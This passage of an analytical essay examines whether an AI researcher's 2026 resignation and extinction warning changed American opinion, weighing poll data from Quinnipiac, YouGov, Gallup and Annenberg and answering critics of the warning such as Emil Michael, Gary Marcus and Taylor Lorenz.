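| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | −1 |

The share of people in Quinnipiac's polls who expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed between March and September 2026. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the change between the two polls is about 4.7 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. That rules out a large and lasting jump. The share had risen 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, so the change before the spring poll looks more important than any change by the autumn.

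But the question asks about people's day-to-day lives, so it may not capture a change in their views on extinction. A nurse might decide after reading Coxon that AI could kill everyone in 2035 and still expect it to save her an hour of paperwork tomorrow. Any effect could also have faded before the pollsters called. In the experiment with randomly timed news articles, the extra discussion had disappeared by the sixth day, and Quinnipiac published its results three weeks after the resignation.

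Opposition to data centers did rise by more than the margin of error. American opinion about AI could therefore still change in those six months, though it did so on the most local issue. Coxon is unlikely to have caused the rise, since the backlash was growing well before he resigned.

YouGov's figures on concern about AI ending humanity are relevant, but they cover too long a period to isolate the resignation's effect. Liberals' concern rose by 19 points over about three years, and the resignation came only in the last few days of that period. The difference by ideology is another reason to doubt that Coxon's warning caused much of the rise. Politicians of both parties took the warning seriously, so it would probably have raised conservatives' concern at least somewhat too.

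The same YouGov question allows a cleaner test of earlier warnings. On 3 April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement came the next month. On 20 November, the figure was 43% (YouGov, 2023). The polls therefore show no increase in fear of extinction six months after that year's best-known warnings, though the warnings may have raised it briefly in between.

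YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Quinnipiac's. In a poll with *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The poll covered one long weekend, so it shows how worry differed by party but not how quickly it was rising.

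Both pollsters could be right, because people may have become more likely to call the risks very serious without expecting more harm in their own lives. Concern was also rising before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs had grown from 73% to 79% in a year. At that pace, a rise of a point or two between July and late September would have happened anyway, so it would take a clearly larger rise to suggest that the resignation had an effect.

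Even a sudden jump in mid-September would be hard to credit to Coxon alone. In the same few weeks, Americans heard from Hubinger, Hinton, Amodei and Altman, and candidates of both parties talked about AI in their campaigns. A before-and-after comparison can show that opinion changed during those weeks, but not which of these events changed it or what would have happened if Coxon had kept his job.

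A poll that happened to be running around the time of the resignation, say from 5 to 12 September, may still provide better evidence. The pollster could compare people who answered just before the resignation with those who answered just after it. The two groups should otherwise be similar, and little else would have had time to affect their answers. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

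Another option is to question the same people again, so that a change in their answers can't come from picking a different sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center already has a suitable panel. Its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports that 1,241 of the 1,320 adults interviewed between 16 June and 19 July had also taken part in the previous round that winter. The summer interviews ended two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which makes them a very good baseline. New interviews would measure the combined effect of the break-in, the resignation and everything after, but couldn't separate one from another.

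How long any change lasted is also unknown. Pew Research Center last asked its annual question in late June, and no published survey series seems to have asked about fear of extinction in the same words from the summer into November or December.

### Objections to the warning

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, was the most senior official to dismiss Coxon's post. At a defense conference in Washington on 10 September, he said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", according to The Next Web. He described the post as existing fears gathered into "one well-written tweet", and thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could address the potential harms.

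Michael was right that the post contained little new information. But collecting fears in one place doesn't make them less reasonable, and he offered no argument that they were wrong. He wasn't neutral about Anthropic either. The company and the Pentagon were in court over limits on the military use of its models, and he told reporters on the same occasion that his department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

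The AI researcher Gary Marcus made a more substantial objection. He considers cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but told *Business Insider* that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills every human. Neither Coxon's post nor Hubinger's reply describes one. Ramkumar's outline on PBS partly answers the objection, but its last steps, from drones and robots to nobody being left alive, are the ones Marcus doubts.

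David Sacks demanded that Anthropic pause its share offering pending an investigation of "the claims of the whistleblower". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for *Puck News*, pointed out that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing about their practices that the public didn't already know. It's hard to see what an investigator would have looked for. The offering went ahead that autumn.

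Forlini and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz also complained that Coxon had frightened people without giving them proof or suggesting what they could do. Lorenz called it "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". Forlini wanted screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and said the post named no project to stop and no law to pass.

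The demand for proof partly misses Coxon's argument, which was a prediction about where competition would lead. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so he presumably had no incriminating emails to publish. But he invited the demand by writing that neither company was acting responsibly, and readers are entitled to ask what the companies did.

The complaint that he gave people nothing to do is stronger. His most direct appeal was to other researchers. He urged them to think about what the next few years would feel like and to "call for different conditions". Forlini concedes that his lack of detail may make it easier for them to speak up, since they won't feel they need to gather evidence first. At least one researcher, Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, did speak up, writing in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down.

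Coxon was clearer in interviews about what he wanted. Ramkumar said that Coxon and people who agree with him hope for a globally coordinated slowdown, including an agreement between the United States and China. That is a real proposal, but heads of state would have to carry it out. When a friend of Forlini's, an arts reporter who doesn't cover technology, asked her in a group chat for "any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it", Forlini had no answer from Coxon to pass on.

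Frightening people can leave them feeling helpless, as *The Day After* seems to have done. Forlini feared that the post would create more anxiety than change, and suggested that a more specific post might already have led to some change. She published this two days after the resignation, which was early to judge the post's effect.

Other people on social media told worried readers to call their legislators, a sensible suggestion with the midterms eight weeks away. But Ramkumar noted that the politicians demanding rules agreed on very little about what those rules should be, so callers would first have had to decide which rules to ask for.
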